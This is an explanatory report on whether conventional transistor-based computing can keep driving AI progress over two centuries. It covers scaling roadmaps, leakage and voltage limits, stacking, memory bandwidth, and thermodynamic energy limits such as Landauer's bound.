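# Can Conventional Digital Computing Sustain AI Progress for the Next Two Centuries?

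## What is being asked, and what would count as a new computing paradigm?

Conventional digital computing processes information as bits, each a 0 or a 1, in electronic circuits made of transistors. Phones, laptops, data centers and nearly all artificial intelligence (AI) depend on it. For most of the technology's history, engineers improved it by making transistors smaller. This is getting harder because the smallest parts of a transistor are approaching the size of atoms, and researchers have proposed other machines that compute with light, continuously varying voltages, or circuits modeled on the brain. This raises two questions. Could conventional digital computing, improved but not replaced, sustain AI progress for the next two centuries? And is it likely to remain the dominant technology for that long?

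By late 2026, AI was already doing a good deal on digital chips, without needing a new kind of computer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported in its *Data Insights* series that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. The institute also found that American adults could identify images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, and that OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) every month. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) surveys the hardware behind chatbots and similar systems and judges brain-like and optical machines promising but not yet ready for production at the largest scale.

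### How a digital chip computes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow through a channel between two others. Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor), a circuit style that pairs a transistor that conducts when its gate voltage is high with one that conducts when its gate voltage is low. In the simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, the two share an input and an output wire. A high input connects the output to ground, which gives a 0, and a low input connects it to the power supply, which gives a 1. Engineers combine such pairs into logic gates for operations like AND and OR, and combine logic gates into adders and multipliers.

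A CMOS circuit uses little energy at rest because one transistor of each pair is off. Switching uses energy because changing the output from 0 to 1 charges the output wire, and changing it back drains that charge to ground. One full cycle draws CV² of energy from the supply, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the supply voltage, and all of it becomes heat. This loss comes from how CMOS circuits operate and is not required for computing in general. Reversible logic, discussed below, is an attempt to avoid most of it.

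Nearly every digital machine is a stored-program computer, which keeps the same wiring from task to task and follows a list of simple instructions held in memory. Given enough time and memory, such a machine can carry out any computation that an algorithm can describe (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*). The drawback is that data must move between memory and processor. Patel and Singh cite an estimate, for an older generation of chips, that fetching one 64-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a calculation on the processor chip takes a few picojoules.

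AI chips use the same switches in a different arrangement. Most of the computation in a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, is multiplying large tables of numbers. These multiplications can run at the same time, so an AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names Nvidia's GPUs (descendants of chips for computer graphics), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples, and estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

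### The units of progress

The basic unit of AI computing is the FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. How much work a FLOP represents depends on the precision of the numbers. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so chip designers have cut common formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

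Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, puts the present figure at about 10^13. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, or 1,000 joules a second, so at that efficiency it performs about 10^16 operations a second. The largest training run Epoch AI had on record by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. One such chip, running continuously, would take about 1,600 years to perform that many, which is why developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips together.

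Numbers of this size are easier to handle as orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten and two are a factor of 100, so when we multiply growth factors, we add their orders of magnitude.

AI developers have three ways to get more out of computing: better chips, more chips and better software. Forethought combines them in a single quantity, effective compute, which amounts to this product:

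effective compute = operations per joule × joules spent × software gain

Better chips perform more operations per joule, and adding chips increases the number of joules used. A tenfold gain in software efficiency lets a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations. A tenfold improvement in each of the three factors would therefore multiply effective compute by a thousand. This measure is useful because gains in one factor can make up for a shortfall in another, so showing that transistors will stop improving is not enough to show that AI will stop improving.

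### Where conventional computing ends

A machine counts as conventional if it represents information as bits, processes them in transistor circuits and discards its switching energy as heat. A machine counts as a new computing paradigm if it computes by a different physical or logical principle. A smaller, stacked or more specialized transistor chip does not qualify. Quantum computing, which uses quantum states instead of ordinary bits, is outside the scope of the question.

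Applied to the main candidates, the definition gives a ladder that runs from small changes to large ones.

| Case | What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New channel material | Current in the transistor flows through germanium, for example, instead of silicon | Conventional |
| Stacked chips | Layers of circuits sit on top of one another, with shorter wires between them | Conventional |
| Single-purpose AI chips | The layout suits one family of calculations | Conventional |
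| Reversible logic | Circuits avoid erasing bits and recover most of their switching energy | New, but disputed |
| Superconducting logic | Very cold switches, in circuits without electrical resistance, replace transistors; the bits remain | New, but disputed |
| Analog arithmetic | A voltage, a current or a light intensity stands for a number directly | New |
| Spiking chips | Artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, and stay idle when none arrive | New, but disputed where the neurons are digital circuits |
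| Optics | Light carries data between chips, or does the arithmetic itself | Conventional for carrying data, new for arithmetic |

Specialists define a new computing paradigm differently because they have different purposes. In *Computing beyond Moore's Law*, Shalf and Leland (2015) use a distinction from a report for a US intelligence research agency, between new paradigms and new ways of implementing an existing one. The report recognizes four models of computation: classical digital, analog, brain-inspired and quantum. All binary electronics belongs to the classical digital model, so on this view reversible and superconducting logic are new ways of implementing an existing paradigm.

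*Beyond CMOS*, from the engineers' association IEEE, distinguishes extensions of CMOS from mechanisms that don't use charge-based transistor switching. By that test, superconducting logic is new, but a spiking chip made of ordinary digital transistors is not.

Programmers care instead about how much of their software would survive. ASCAC's *Future High Performance Computing Capabilities* (2019), from a committee that advises the US Department of Energy, ranks the options by how much they would disrupt existing software. A new transistor that fits into existing designs would disrupt it least. Reversible and superconducting logic come next, because existing software could stay compatible with them. Reconfigurable chips and chips that compute close to memory require new programming methods but mostly keep the stored-program design. Brain-like, analog and quantum machines would be the most disruptive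 and need new algorithms as well as new hardware.

Few people dispute how to classify the least radical changes. IEEE's *Rebooting Computing*, for instance, treats chip stacking and processing near memory as improvements within the silicon paradigm. The dispute over reversible logic matters more. Reversible logic uses bits, and engineers can build it from transistors, so it can reasonably be called conventional. But it is the only form of digital logic that could get below the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that erasing a bit must release. Counting it as conventional therefore removes the firmest physical limit on conventional computing, and leads to a more hopeful answer about the next two centuries even when people agree on the physics. The stricter definition keeps that limit by excluding reversible logic, on the grounds that recovering switching energy is a change in physical principle.

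Analog computing is an example of a deeper change. Ulmann and colleagues use the equation for exponential decay, dx/dt = −λx, in which a quantity x shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. A digital program sets x to 1, calculates the change over a short time step, adds it to x and repeats. The analog version is programmed by its wiring instead of a loop of instructions. An engineer connects an integrator, a circuit whose output accumulates its input over time, to a multiplier that feeds the output back in. The engineer sets the starting voltage, which represents x, to 1, and the voltage then falls along the decay curve.

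Spiking chips are a similar case. *Neuromorphic-based metaheuristics* (2025) explains that the structure of the network and its parameters take the place of explicit instructions. This difference in logic makes the chips a new paradigm even when their neurons consist of standard transistors. Some uses of optics also qualify, while others do not. An optical link between two digital chips only moves bits, but ASCAC also describes an optical neural network in which the strength of laser signals encodes the numbers and the light multiplies them as it travels.

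A new paradigm would not let AI compute anything that digital machines cannot. Ulmann and colleagues review proofs that a standard mathematical model of analog computers can compute exactly the same functions as the Turing machine, the standard model of digital computers. Idealized analog machines that handle infinitely precise numbers seem to do more, but this advantage disappears once the computation has to withstand small disturbances, as it must in any physical machine. A new paradigm could still be faster, more energy-efficient or cheaper, and a thousandfold saving in energy would completely change the economics of AI. If digital computing proves insufficient, it will therefore be because it is too slow, uses too much energy or costs too much.

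### Enough for what, and for how long?

Whether conventional computing would suffice for two centuries is a separate question from whether it will persist. It might be good enough and still be replaced by something cheaper, or it might stop improving and stay in use because nothing better arrives. Persistence here refers to the paradigm, not to any particular circuit. Shalf and Leland recount that in the 1980s the industry abandoned bipolar transistors for CMOS because their heat had become unmanageable. Computers built with CMOS still represented information as bits in transistor circuits, so the paradigm persisted.

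A new paradigm need not replace digital computing everywhere either. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, argues that brain-inspired and quantum machines will complement digital electronics but cannot take over what it does well, such as exact and reproducible calculation. This argument is strong for accounting or word processing but weaker for AI, which already runs on 4-bit numbers and so has less use for exactness than almost any other heavy user of computing. Digital chips could continue to process bank records while some other machine runs the AI, and conventional computing would then have lost its dominance in the sense that matters for AI.

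"Sustain AI progress" is also ambiguous. It can mean growth at today's rate for the whole 200 years, continued growth, however slow, or enough progress to reach a fixed level of ability, such as an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Take growth at today's rate. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. Over two centuries that compounds to

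2.5^200 = 10^(200 × 0.398) ≈ 4 × 10^79

or roughly 10^80. The world's AI computing power in May 2026 equaled about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplied by that factor, it would come to about eight million H100s for every atom in the observable universe, which holds around 10^80 atoms by the usual estimate.

The exact growth rate hardly matters. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth in total capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would compound to a factor of about 10^104 over two centuries. Even at 40% a year, the pace at which leading chips have been gaining in energy efficiency, the factor would be about 10^29. That is far more than the roughly 20 orders of magnitude possible, by Forethought's estimates, with non-reversible hardware powered by the sun's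 entire output. No computing paradigm could sustain today's growth rate for two centuries, so conventional chips' inability to do so is not a reason to prefer their rivals.

Requiring only that computing power keep growing, however slowly, is a far weaker demand. At 1% a year, computing power multiplies about seven times in 200 years, and at 2% about fifty times. Both are smaller than the roughly 200-fold gain that Forethought, citing Epoch AI, still expects from better chips within the current paradigm. Physics would permit this growth, but few people would call 1% a year sustained progress after a decade of doublings, so the answer depends on how slow a pace still counts.

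Reaching a fixed level of ability is a different problem again, because it requires a finite but unknown amount of effective compute and no particular pace of progress. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, some 500 times fewer than training Grok 4 took. The comparison between brains and chips is loose, but if it is even roughly right, digital chips already supply enough raw arithmetic for human-level learning, and AI falls short of that level largely because of its software.

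## How much further can transistors shrink and stack?

For decades a smaller transistor was better in every respect: it took up less room, switched faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. Suppose a new generation of chips divides every length in the transistor by a factor s, and divides the supply voltage by s as well. The electric field inside the transistor, measured in volts per nanometer, stays the same, so the device works as before at a smaller size. Several things follow:

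- The same area holds s² times as many transistors.
- Capacitance falls by a factor of s, so the energy of one switching cycle, CV², falls by s³.
- Each transistor switches s times as fast.
- Power per transistor (energy per cycle times cycles per second) falls by s², which cancels the increase in their number. The chip gives off no more heat per square millimeter than before.

The usual step was s ≈ 1.4, so each generation had twice as many transistors. Each transistor ran 1.4 times as fast and used little more than a third of the energy per cycle, so the chip got no hotter.

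### Why the voltage stopped falling

The pattern broke down in the mid-2000s because a transistor never turns off completely. The gate stops the current by raising an energy barrier in the channel. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, though, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so a tenfold cut in current takes a change in gate voltage of at least

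(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 26 mV × 2.3 ≈ 60 millivolts

at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. No length appears in the formula, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help.

If a transistor begins to conduct at 300 millivolts, the current that leaks through it with the gate at zero volts is about 1/100,000 of the current at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 200 millivolts, so that the chip can run on a lower supply voltage, increases the leakage about 46 times. On a chip with a billion transistors, this leakage produces heat even when nothing is switching.

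Chipmakers cut the supply voltage from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1 volt, but it has barely fallen since. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* describes plans for power delivery up to 2032 that still end with 0.8 volts. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of s reduces the energy per cycle by a factor of s instead of s³. Heat per square millimeter then rises by 40% a generation even if the chip runs no faster. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds at a few billion cycles a second and using the extra transistors to add processors that work side by side. This suits the parallel arithmetic of AI better than it suits most software.

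Getting below the 60-millivolt limit is possible but difficult. The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder chip leaks less, but refrigeration takes energy. Researchers have also built transistors in which electrons pass through the barrier instead of climbing over it. Some of these switch more steeply than the limit allows for ordinary transistors, but they have carried too little current to compete.

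### Tunneling, and the trouble with memory

In an ordinary transistor, electrons passing through a barrier cause unwanted leakage. This quantum effect, called tunneling, occurs because an electron behaves partly as a wave, which extends a short way into any barrier and can emerge on the far side of a thin one. The leakage grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner.

Tunneling became a practical problem in the insulating layer between the gate and the channel, which by the mid-2000s was only about five atoms thick. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* recounts that Intel got past this in 2007 with a hafnium-based insulator, which can be thicker while giving the gate the same control over the channel. But as the channel gets shorter, the voltage at its far end also starts to control the current, and the gate can no longer shut it off. Chipmakers therefore moved from flat transistors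 to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around three sides of an upright fin of silicon, and are now moving to nanosheets, thin horizontal strips with the gate on all four sides. No gate shape can stop electrons from tunneling along the channel, which becomes serious at lengths of a few nanometers. This is one reason gates are still more than ten nanometers long.

Memory has shrunk more slowly than logic. SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip, usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The cell must keep its bit when a circuit reads it but change it when a circuit writes a new one, so the strengths of the transistors must be carefully balanced. This is harder with smaller transistors, which vary more because a few misplaced atoms affect them more, and a chip with hundreds of millions of cells has to tolerate the rare bad ones. SRAM cells also already use nearly the smallest transistors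 available, which leaves less room to shrink them than logic. According to Mujtaba, their area stayed the same in the generation introduced in 2023. DRAM, the main memory on separate chips, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. If the capacitor holds too little charge, the circuit that reads it can't distinguish a 1 from a 0.

### imec's roadmap to the 2040s

The most detailed public plan for the next two decades comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented a new version in May 2026. The newsletter article *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious, 2026) covers the plan from the N2 node, or manufacturing generation, now in mass production, to the A2 node in about 2041. N2 is short for 2 nanometers and A2 for 2 angstroms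 (0.2 nanometers), but these are marketing names, and nothing on the chip is that size.

Two real measurements are more informative. Gate pitch is the distance between the centers of neighboring transistor gates, and cell height is the height of a standard cell, the ready-made block from which designers build logic. Published versions of the roadmap agree on the order of the nodes but not on the dates. The table compares the years in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* with Mujtaba's, which are mostly later. The two sources may be dating different milestones, but Mujtaba's years mark the end of development, so the corresponding production dates would be even later. The density column is calculated from gate pitch and cell height.

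| Node | Year in Tom's Hardware | Year in Mujtaba | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density, N2 = 1 | Transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 2025 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 | Nanosheet |
| A14 | 2028 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 | Nanosheet |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 | Nanosheet |
| A7 | 2033 | 2034 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 | Probably stacked |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 2036–37 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 | Stacked |
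| A3 | 2038 | 2040 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 | Stacked |
| A2 | not listed (about 2041 in Always Be Curious) | 2043 | – | – | – | Channels a few atoms thick |

Gate pitch times cell height is a common proxy for the area a piece of logic takes up. It falls from 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometers at N2 to 39 × 50 = 1,950 at A3, so density rises by a factor of 3.25 in about 12 years. That is roughly 10% a year, or below 9% on Mujtaba's dates. Moore's law, in its usual form of a doubling every two years, would mean 41% a year and a factor of 64 over the same 12 years.

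The largest part of the density gain comes from cutting the height of a cell from six wiring tracks to three, which contributes a factor of 2 but leaves few tracks to remove. Placing the gates closer together contributes a factor of only 1.23, and placing the wires closer together contributes 1.32. TSMC's 2023 chips already had a gate pitch of 45 nanometers, and the pitch stays at 42 from A10 to A5. Tom's Hardware calls this lack of change almost an admission that classical scaling is running out.

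#### Stacked transistors

The main device for saving tracks is the complementary FET, or CFET. The n-type and p-type transistors of a CMOS pair now sit side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, and Mujtaba gives a density gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times over nanosheets.

Manufacturers can build a CFET in two ways. The monolithic method builds both transistors in a single sequence of steps, which requires etching and filling very tall, narrow structures. The sequential method builds the top and bottom transistors separately. Its steps are simpler, but the wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made) must be flipped twice, which distorts it and makes the layers hard to align. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, favors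 the monolithic method as the faster route to production. After imec improved the electrical contacts to the bottom transistors from the back of the wafer, the share of bottom transistors that survived manufacture rose from 45% to 85%, and their current rose fivefold. TSMC has made a working test circuit of about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). These results are real progress, but a commercial processor has billions of transistors and can tolerate hardly any failures. A first product in the early 2030s looks plausible but is far from certain.

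#### Channels a few atoms thick

To make gates shorter without losing control of the current, engineers need thinner channels. Silicon is poorly suited to this because electrons move through it much less easily when it is thinner than about 5 nanometers. Some other materials naturally form sheets that are only a few atoms thick and still conduct well. The leading candidates for transistors made from these two-dimensional (2D) materials are molybdenum disulfide, tungsten disulfide and tungsten diselenide.

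In June 2026 imec, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, presented the best evidence so far that factories could use 2D materials in transistors. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (2026) reports that the team made both types of transistor on one 300-millimeter wafer, the industry's standard size. They used molybdenum disulfide for the n-type and one of the tungsten compounds for the p-type. The gate pitch was 50 nanometers, close to the 48 nanometers of today's N2, and the channels were as short as 28 nanometers. Both types turned off at zero gate voltage, as a CMOS circuit needs. In 94% of the transistors, the highest current was more than 100,000 times the lowest.

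The pitch is the important number because earlier 2D transistors had large contacts to keep electrical resistance down, which made them useless for dense chips. Even with 94% of transistors working, a circuit of 100 would work only about once in 500 attempts if failures were independent. The team also grew the thin sheets elsewhere and had to transfer them onto the wafer. After a 2022 conference, SemiAnalysis identified this transfer as one of the main obstacles to mass production because the usual methods leave residue.

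2D materials don't remove the 60-millivolt limit either. The laboratory devices SemiAnalysis describes needed at least 72 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. A 2D transistor can be smaller than a silicon one, but it can't bring back the voltage reductions that came with Dennard scaling.

#### Printing and wiring

Factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The narrowest line they can print depends on the wavelength and on the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the mirrors gather. Current machines have an NA of 0.33 and resolve lines of 13 nanometers. The next type, High-NA, has an NA of 0.55 and resolves lines of 8 nanometers. Intel received the first High-NA machine for research in 2023. Imec expects chipmakers to use High-NA in production from the A14 node, though Tom's Hardware notes that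 TSMC does not plan to use it for that node.

By the same proportion, a hyper-NA machine, with an NA of 0.75, would print lines just under 6 nanometers wide. The A3 node may need it, since its wires are 12 to 16 nanometers apart from center to center, which means lines of 6 to 8 nanometers. The light travels in a vacuum, where NA must stay below 1, so a single exposure could not print lines narrower than about 4 nanometers. Finer patterns would take several exposures per layer or light of a shorter wavelength, and either would cost more.

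Copper wires resist current more as they narrow, and the lining that keeps the copper from spreading into the surrounding material takes up a growing share of their width. In Mujtaba's version of the roadmap, ruthenium wires with air gaps between them begin to replace copper at A10, and less familiar compounds may follow at A5.

### What stacking and packaging add

Gates are barely getting closer together, so imec looks for much of the further gain in the third dimension. One such change, backside power delivery, is already reaching production. In older designs, current enters at the top of the chip and loses energy as it passes through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. Bringing it in from underneath shortens the path and leaves more room on the front for signals.

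A more ambitious idea is CMOS 2.0, imec's name for building a processor as a stack of layers, each made with the process that suits it best. imec's Julien Ryckaert explained in 2024 that in a design with a billion transistors, some must be small and others must drive strong signals down long wires, so the two kinds could go in separate layers. Memory, which gains little from the newest process, could have a cheaper layer of its own. Splitting a processor this way depends on very dense connections between layers. By 2023 imec had bonded wafers with copper contacts 400 nanometers apart, or about six million per square millimeter.

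AI chips already depend on a coarser kind of stacking, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips with very wide data paths. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* notes that every leading AI chip uses it. The HBM and the processor sit together on a silicon base, the interposer, which for now mostly carries signals between them. The roadmap adds optical links to the interposer from A10 and fast memory from A5. Always Be Curious reports that memory density on the interposer rises from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimeter by A2, and that the data rate of its fast memory rises 200-fold between A14 and A2. Keeping data this close to the processor should cut the energy needed to move each bit by about a factor of ten.

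Heat is the main limit on stacking layers that do arithmetic. Suppose ten identical layers are stacked and only the top one touches the cooling plate. Ten times as much heat must leave through the same surface. If the cooling plate is the bottleneck, the stack runs ten times as far above the coolant's temperature as a single layer would. If the resistance to heat lies between the layers instead, each layer's heat has to cross all the layers above it. The temperature rises then add up as 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10, so the bottom layer runs 55 times as far above the coolant's temperature. Channels of coolant inside the stack would help, but they would take up space and add complexity. Memory is easier to stack than logic because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

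Stacking helps most where it shortens wires. It puts more transistors on each square millimeter but hardly changes the energy of a switching cycle, which has its own lower limit. A stack of ten equally efficient processors needs about ten times the power of one, much as ten separate chips would.

### Why AI capacity has grown faster than arithmetic

Shorter paths to memory would still help AI a great deal. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip must read the model's learned numbers from memory for every word or word fragment. For a single user, it does only about two operations with each number it reads, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each number for all of them, but each user's conversation also needs its own stored record. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, make those records long. Agents' demands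 also vary a good deal from one use to another, so *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for data centers with a wider mix of processors and memory.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore introduced an index for Epoch AI that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

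Both figures include the effect of selling more chips. Their ratio, about 1.8, is the extra agent work obtained from each unit of arithmetic. None of this gain required a new kind of transistor. It fits Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2022.

The finding is good evidence that slower transistor scaling need not mean slower AI progress, at least for a while. But this kind of gain comes from memory catching up with the arithmetic units. Once memory can supply data as fast as they can process it, more bandwidth adds little, and the speed and energy use of the transistors limit performance again.

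### How long the industry expects to keep going

People close to the industry are confident. Always Be Curious describes a research pipeline with enough engineering concepts for the next 20 years. SemiAnalysis quotes imec's Sri Samavedam as saying that an idea usually takes about 20 years to go from demonstration to manufacturing, so the transistors of 2047 have probably already worked in a laboratory. The article goes further and calls 2D materials inevitable, on the grounds that the industry has solved every such problem before. However, its co-author Lab 91 sells equipment for handling 2D materials. The article also gives a counterexample: carbon nanotubes, another proposed successor to silicon, remain very hard to manufacture after more than 30 years of research.

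Others expect the end much sooner. Shalf wrote in 2020 that the miniaturization behind Moore's law would flatten by about 2025. That forecast was nearly right for gate pitch but too early for density. Forethought estimates that today's kind of chip will improve another 200-fold, a gain that would run out in about 16 years if energy efficiency kept rising by 40% a year.

The two camps disagree less than it seems, largely because they measure different things. The evidence for another 15 to 20 years of denser chips is fairly strong. The main devices exist, at least as laboratory samples, and large companies are paying to develop them. Earlier forecasts that scaling would end have also failed. But the optimists' case rests on a list of known ideas, and Mujtaba's list stops in 2046.

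If density kept growing by 10% a year, the patch of chip that measures 1,950 square nanometers at A3 would shrink to the area of a single silicon atom about a century later. If the patch stayed at its A3 size and all further growth came from stacking, a chip would need some 60 million layers by 2226 and would be six meters thick even at a tenth of a micrometer per layer.

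## How close are digital chips to the physical limit on energy use?

Stacking chips does little to raise the number of operations per joule, which also has a limit. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and the best AI chips use about four million times as much energy per operation as this minimum would allow. Ordinary transistor circuits can close only a small part of that gap. Estimates of the possible efficiency gain range from about tenfold to about a thousandfold.

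### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit must release heat. A box containing a single gas molecule illustrates why. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule's position stores the bit: left means 0 and right means 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left wherever it started. To do this without looking, remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule keeps striking the piston, and its average pressure at volume v is kT/v, where k is again Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The work needed to halve the volume from V to V/2 is therefore

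W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, taken from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The molecule ends at the same temperature, and so with the same energy, which means that all this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) it comes to

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule would erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

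The calculation assumes that the piston moves infinitely slowly. A fast piston heats the molecule and meets more resistance. Any computation that finishes in a finite time therefore uses more energy than the limit, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out. Cooling the chip doesn't lower the minimum total energy. Erasing a bit at a lower temperature releases less heat, but even a perfect refrigerator needs work to pump that heat into a warm room, which brings the total back to at least kT ln 2, where T is the room's temperature.

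### Why a working switch costs more

A bit stored at the Landauer energy would be useless. An energy barrier keeps a 0 from turning into a 1, but heat occasionally carries the bit over it. The chance of an error at each switching event is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If E is only the Landauer energy, kT ln 2, the chance is one in two.

Take a chip with 80 billion transistors that runs at two billion cycles a second, and suppose a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle. That makes 1.6 × 10^19 switches a second, or 5 × 10^26 a year. Keeping errors down to about one a year requires a barrier of

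kT × ln(5 × 10^26) ≈ 61 kT ≈ 2.5 × 10^-19 joules

which is some 90 times the Landauer limit. Beyond that point, extra reliability is cheap, because making errors a thousand times rarer adds only 7 kT. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical floor for exact logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). Neural networks tolerate some wrong results, so their arithmetic could run below this floor, though the circuits that fetch instructions and find data in memory could not.

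Charging the wires costs more again. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter. This figure has hardly changed since 2007, because the capacitance of a given length of wire depends on the wire's proportions and its distance from its neighbors relative to its width, so shrinking everything together leaves it the same. A wire 240 nanometers long, charged to 0.7 volts, uses

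CV² = (2 × 10^-10 farads per meter × 2.4 × 10^-7 meters) × 0.7² ≈ 2.4 × 10^-17 joules

That is 24 attojoules, or 60 times the floor for a reliable switch and about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Long wires also require repeaters, which are gates that strengthen signals along the way but compute nothing. Markov reported that repeaters made up 50 to 80% of the gates in fast chips.

Lowering the voltage can save energy, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory, a transistor circuit can still distinguish 0 from 1 at 36 millivolts. But by the 60-millivolt rule, a change of 36 millivolts alters the current by a factor of only 10^(36/60) ≈ 4, too little for complex logic to work. Below about 0.2 volts, leakage usually makes the energy per operation rise again, because circuits run slower at lower voltages and so leak for longer during each operation.

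### From one switch to one operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, turned these costs into an estimate for a complete arithmetic operation. Their work is the source of the 200-fold figure that Forethought uses for today's kind of chip. The model has one term for switching transistors and another for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

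Q is the energy per switch and N the number of transistors that switch. C is the capacitance of a meter of wire, L the average length of a charged wire, W the number of wires charged and V the supply voltage. For each variable, Ho and colleagues set a range of values that they thought a fully optimized chip might reach.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Published estimates for reliable switching, about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
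| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with and without overhead |
| C, capacitance per meter | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | Between a tenth of today's value and today's value |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5 to 38 nm |
| W, wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One wire for each switch |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Laboratory results at the low end, an industry roadmap at the high end |

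The number of switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It uses 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. These need 6, 28 and 12 transistors each, for a total of 96 + 224 + 48 = 368, which Ho and colleagues rounded down to 300 to allow for a more compact design. In a typical circuit, about a tenth of the transistors switch in any cycle, which gives 30 switches. The top of the range, 3,000, assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits add ten times as many.

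They checked the overhead against Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Dividing the transistors among the 16-bit operations the chip completes in each cycle gives about 148,000 per operation, or about 49,000 if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800, so roughly nine tenths of those 49,000 transistors do something other than multiply.

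At the geometric midpoints of their ranges, switching and wires use almost the same energy, about 5 × 10^-17 joules each, which together would allow about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. But the ranges are wide, so Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that drew values at random from each one, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and allowed for possible correlations between some of the quantities. In most draws, either switching or wiring uses much more energy than the other and so determines the total. The geometric mean of the results is therefore lower, at 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

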